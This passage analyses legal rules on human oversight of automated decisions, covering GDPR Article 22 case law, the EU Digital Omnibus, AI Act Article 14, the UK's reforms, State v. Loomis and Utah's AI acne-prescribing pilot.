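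The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having someone click "approve". Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had given the drivers a hearing, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Information and authority improve accuracy by helping a reviewer catch false accusations. A hearing can do the same, but someone accused of fraud also has a claim to be heard even if it would not change the result.

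### Two rulings on credit scores

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that calculates a credit score makes an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a low score to someone whom a bank then refused a loan, and it argued that only the bank had made a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was low. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lack protection, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so organisations must comply even if nobody objects.

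The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human signature, but strong reliance is difficult to measure. If loan officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, they may be deferring to the score, or they may have read each file and reached the same conclusion. The rate of agreement is consistent with both explanations. A better test would be to vary the score and see whether the decisions change, as Lee and colleagues did with admissions officers. If the loan officers would have refused the same people anyway, they were not relying on the score.

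In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. For example, the company might tell a customer that they would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

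This right serves what Vredenburgh called informed self-advocacy, although it goes further than the general descriptions she thought would usually be enough. A machine that could explain its decisions properly would satisfy the right, so it does not favour human deciders. The right also helps people find errors and build a case. Turki reports that six Uber drivers used their rights of access to find out how the company's systems affected their work. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems.

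### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the EU's digital laws. As of December 2026, the EU has adopted the part that amends the AI Act but not the part that would amend the GDPR, so Article 22 of the GDPR remains unchanged. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026, but that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own. According to Turki, Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November.

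The disagreement is partly about what makes automation "necessary" for a contract. At present, if a person could make the decision just as effectively, that can count against an organisation's claim that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's proposal, it would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to past cases. They concluded that Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automated fraud detection, even if a person could have made the decisions.

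The present test already includes an outcome-based comparison. If a lender's staff and its model each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants, at similar speed and cost, an applicant can argue that the lender had no need to automate. If the staff wrongly refuse 6% and the model only 2%, that argument is much weaker, because the staff are not equally effective. The Commission's change would let a lender rely on the exception without showing that its model is any better than its staff. The better-decision argument does not justify a change this broad, because it supports automation only where the machine does better.

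EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would also move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have resisted that change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the article's structure unchanged. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, five months before the Council settled its position, again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it still makes one of the exceptions easier to use, by providing that an organisation may automate a decision even though a human could have made it.

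### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many that help public agencies decide who gets benefits or lenders decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

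Most of these duties do not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the omnibus amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, the omnibus postpones the rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

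Article 14 is mainly outcome-based. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it treats even rights as things that oversight should protect from harm. Some consequentialists similarly count respect for rights among good results. The article does not entitle an applicant to have a person read their file, although another part of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions.

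Article 14 aims at results but includes few requirements about whether overseers improve them. The caseworker in the earlier example could have every ability the article lists and still raise wrongful refusals from 500 to 775. That caseworker's main fault was overriding correct outputs, but the article's only warning is about relying on the machine too much. Someone who is aware of automation bias may also still be unable to resist it. An agency could comply with the article and still give the false reassurance that Green criticises, unless it also re-examined a sample of its reviewers' overrides.

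The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With some exceptions for policing, migration and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second person will catch more false matches if they have not seen the first person's answer. Berger and colleagues keep human and machine judgments separate for the same reason.

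### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to fully automate most significant decisions. It must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts.

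The main change affects people who do not ask for a review. Suppose a lender's model refuses 500 creditworthy people, 250 of them ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 200 of those refusals. The other 300 still have no loan, and no person ever looked at the applications of the 250 who did not ask. Under the EU's rule, a lender that could not use an exception would have had to involve a person in all 500 decisions, although that person might have approved the refusals without much thought.

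The UK's approach fits the argument from answerability fairly well, because anyone who asks can get a person to reconsider the decision. But it also lets a machine make a grave decision without any person facing what that decision will do to someone, so it fits Susienka's argument badly. The duty to tell people about a decision matters as much as the right to contest it, as Michigan's unanswered questionnaires show.

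### Risk scores that may not be determinative

American courts have taken a different approach to advice from machines. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting. His sentencing report included a high-risk assessment from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the assessment violated due process because the company kept its method secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy, and because the score drew on data about groups when he was entitled to an individual sentence. He also objected that the tool took gender into account.

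In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may consider a score as long as it is not the deciding factor. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports that contain a score must warn, among other things, that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

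The warnings are about accuracy, while the requirement for independent reasons protects the defendant's claim to an individual sentence. It is unclear how well that requirement works. If the other factors in a case could justify anything from four to seven years, a judge who would have chosen five might choose six after seeing a high score. The judge could still give a sound explanation based on the other factors, and might sincerely believe it, but the defendant would spend an extra year in prison because of the score. An appeal court that read only the explanation would not discover this.

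The ruling is also an awkward compromise on accuracy. If a tool predicts reoffending better than judges do, forbidding them to rely on it when setting the length of a sentence gives up some of the benefit. If the tool is poor, a judge who has been warned about it still does not know how much to discount the score. The ruling makes more sense if sentencing is mainly about what someone deserves, which a risk score does not measure.

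### Licensing by results in Utah

Utah is an example of a state loosening human oversight in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, together with the agency that regulates an industry, can temporarily relax the rules for a particular AI product. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

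The pilot therefore starts with a human in the loop and ends with someone supervising the system as a whole. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients send photographs of their face and have weekly check-ins, and those who do not improve go to a clinician. The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin. The company sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it served and what outcomes it observed.

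A few hundred patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the physician found no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. KSL reports that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps, but live patients may differ from test cases. The weekly sample is therefore important evidence, even though it comes after the state has relaxed oversight.

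Reaching the 101st patient does not in itself show that the system works. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's rules for a related pilot, oversight drops to monthly sampling only after physicians have agreed with the AI on over 98% of the first 250 requests and then on over 99% of the next 1,000. If physicians disagreed with the AI 3% of the time, it would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first test but would almost certainly fail the second. Both tests measure agreement, so a correct AI decision would count against the system if the physician wrongly disagreed.

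Of these arrangements, this is the closest to Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision, but the state protects more than results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, forbids the company to imply the state's endorsement in advertising or to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. An injured patient therefore has a company to hold responsible, even if no physician saw the prescription.

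Not all doctors have accepted the approach. In a letter, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board raised concerns about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce answered the letter in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state's AI policy director told KSL that board members had helped develop the acne pilot.

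Acne is a favourable case for licensing by results because patients choose the service, the stakes are usually low, and a clinician can see whether someone's skin has improved. The arguments from respect and equality give little reason to object, since nobody is passing judgment on the patient. A bail court could not easily copy the scheme, because it never learns what detained defendants would have done if released, and defendants have not chosen to take part.

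### Forms of involvement that the law overlooks

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) argues that both Article 22 and Article 14 take too simple a view of human involvement. It borrows the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what computers can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer; here the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change the set of possible outputs, and the power to stop the program does not count.

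This gives three main arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the machine sends the person no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, the machine sends exactly one query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In an involved interaction, the machine sends several queries and uses the answers as it runs. For example, a route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or use the driver's input throughout on when to leave and where to stop.

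A caseworker who can only hold back a refusal is doing trivial monitoring. One who sees the machine's assessment and then chooses whether to pay or refuse performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the machine might prompt the caseworker to judge first whether a payslip looks genuine, then whether two people with the same surname live together, and use both answers in its calculation. Article 22 does not distinguish these arrangements, although the court in the Uber case did ask what reviewers could change. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override an output as well as stop the machine, but it does not require the machine to use human input before producing one.

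Chiodo and colleagues think involved interactions have the greatest potential for safety. Each question also shows the person something about what the machine is doing, which makes the result easier to explain. But responsibility is harder to assign when the person and the machine have both shaped the result at many points. They consider this trade-off unavoidable. It is a problem for anyone who wants answerability, which requires both reasons and someone to hold responsible.

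Any safety gain also depends on good answers. If a caseworker answers each of ten questions correctly 98% of the time, and one wrong answer is enough to spoil a decision, the caseworker's mistakes will spoil about 18% of decisions. Regulators would also struggle to check the arrangement, because a company could have its machine ask many questions and ignore the answers, and from outside this would look like close collaboration.

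In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Adam-Prassl examines the reasons people have given for the right in Article 22, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl proposes instead to involve people before, after and above the loop. For example, the people affected might have a say in a system's aims and a way to contest its decisions, and regulators might audit it.

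The criticism is convincing about accuracy, because a general requirement to add a person can easily make decisions worse. It is less clear that the right has otherwise failed the people it was meant to protect. Three of the four Uber drivers succeeded because the law required human intervention and a court examined what the reviewers had been able to do. If courts rarely check this, companies can comply by having someone sign off on each decision. But a right to contest decisions would have the same weakness if the official hearing the complaint had no time to read the file or no power to change the result.
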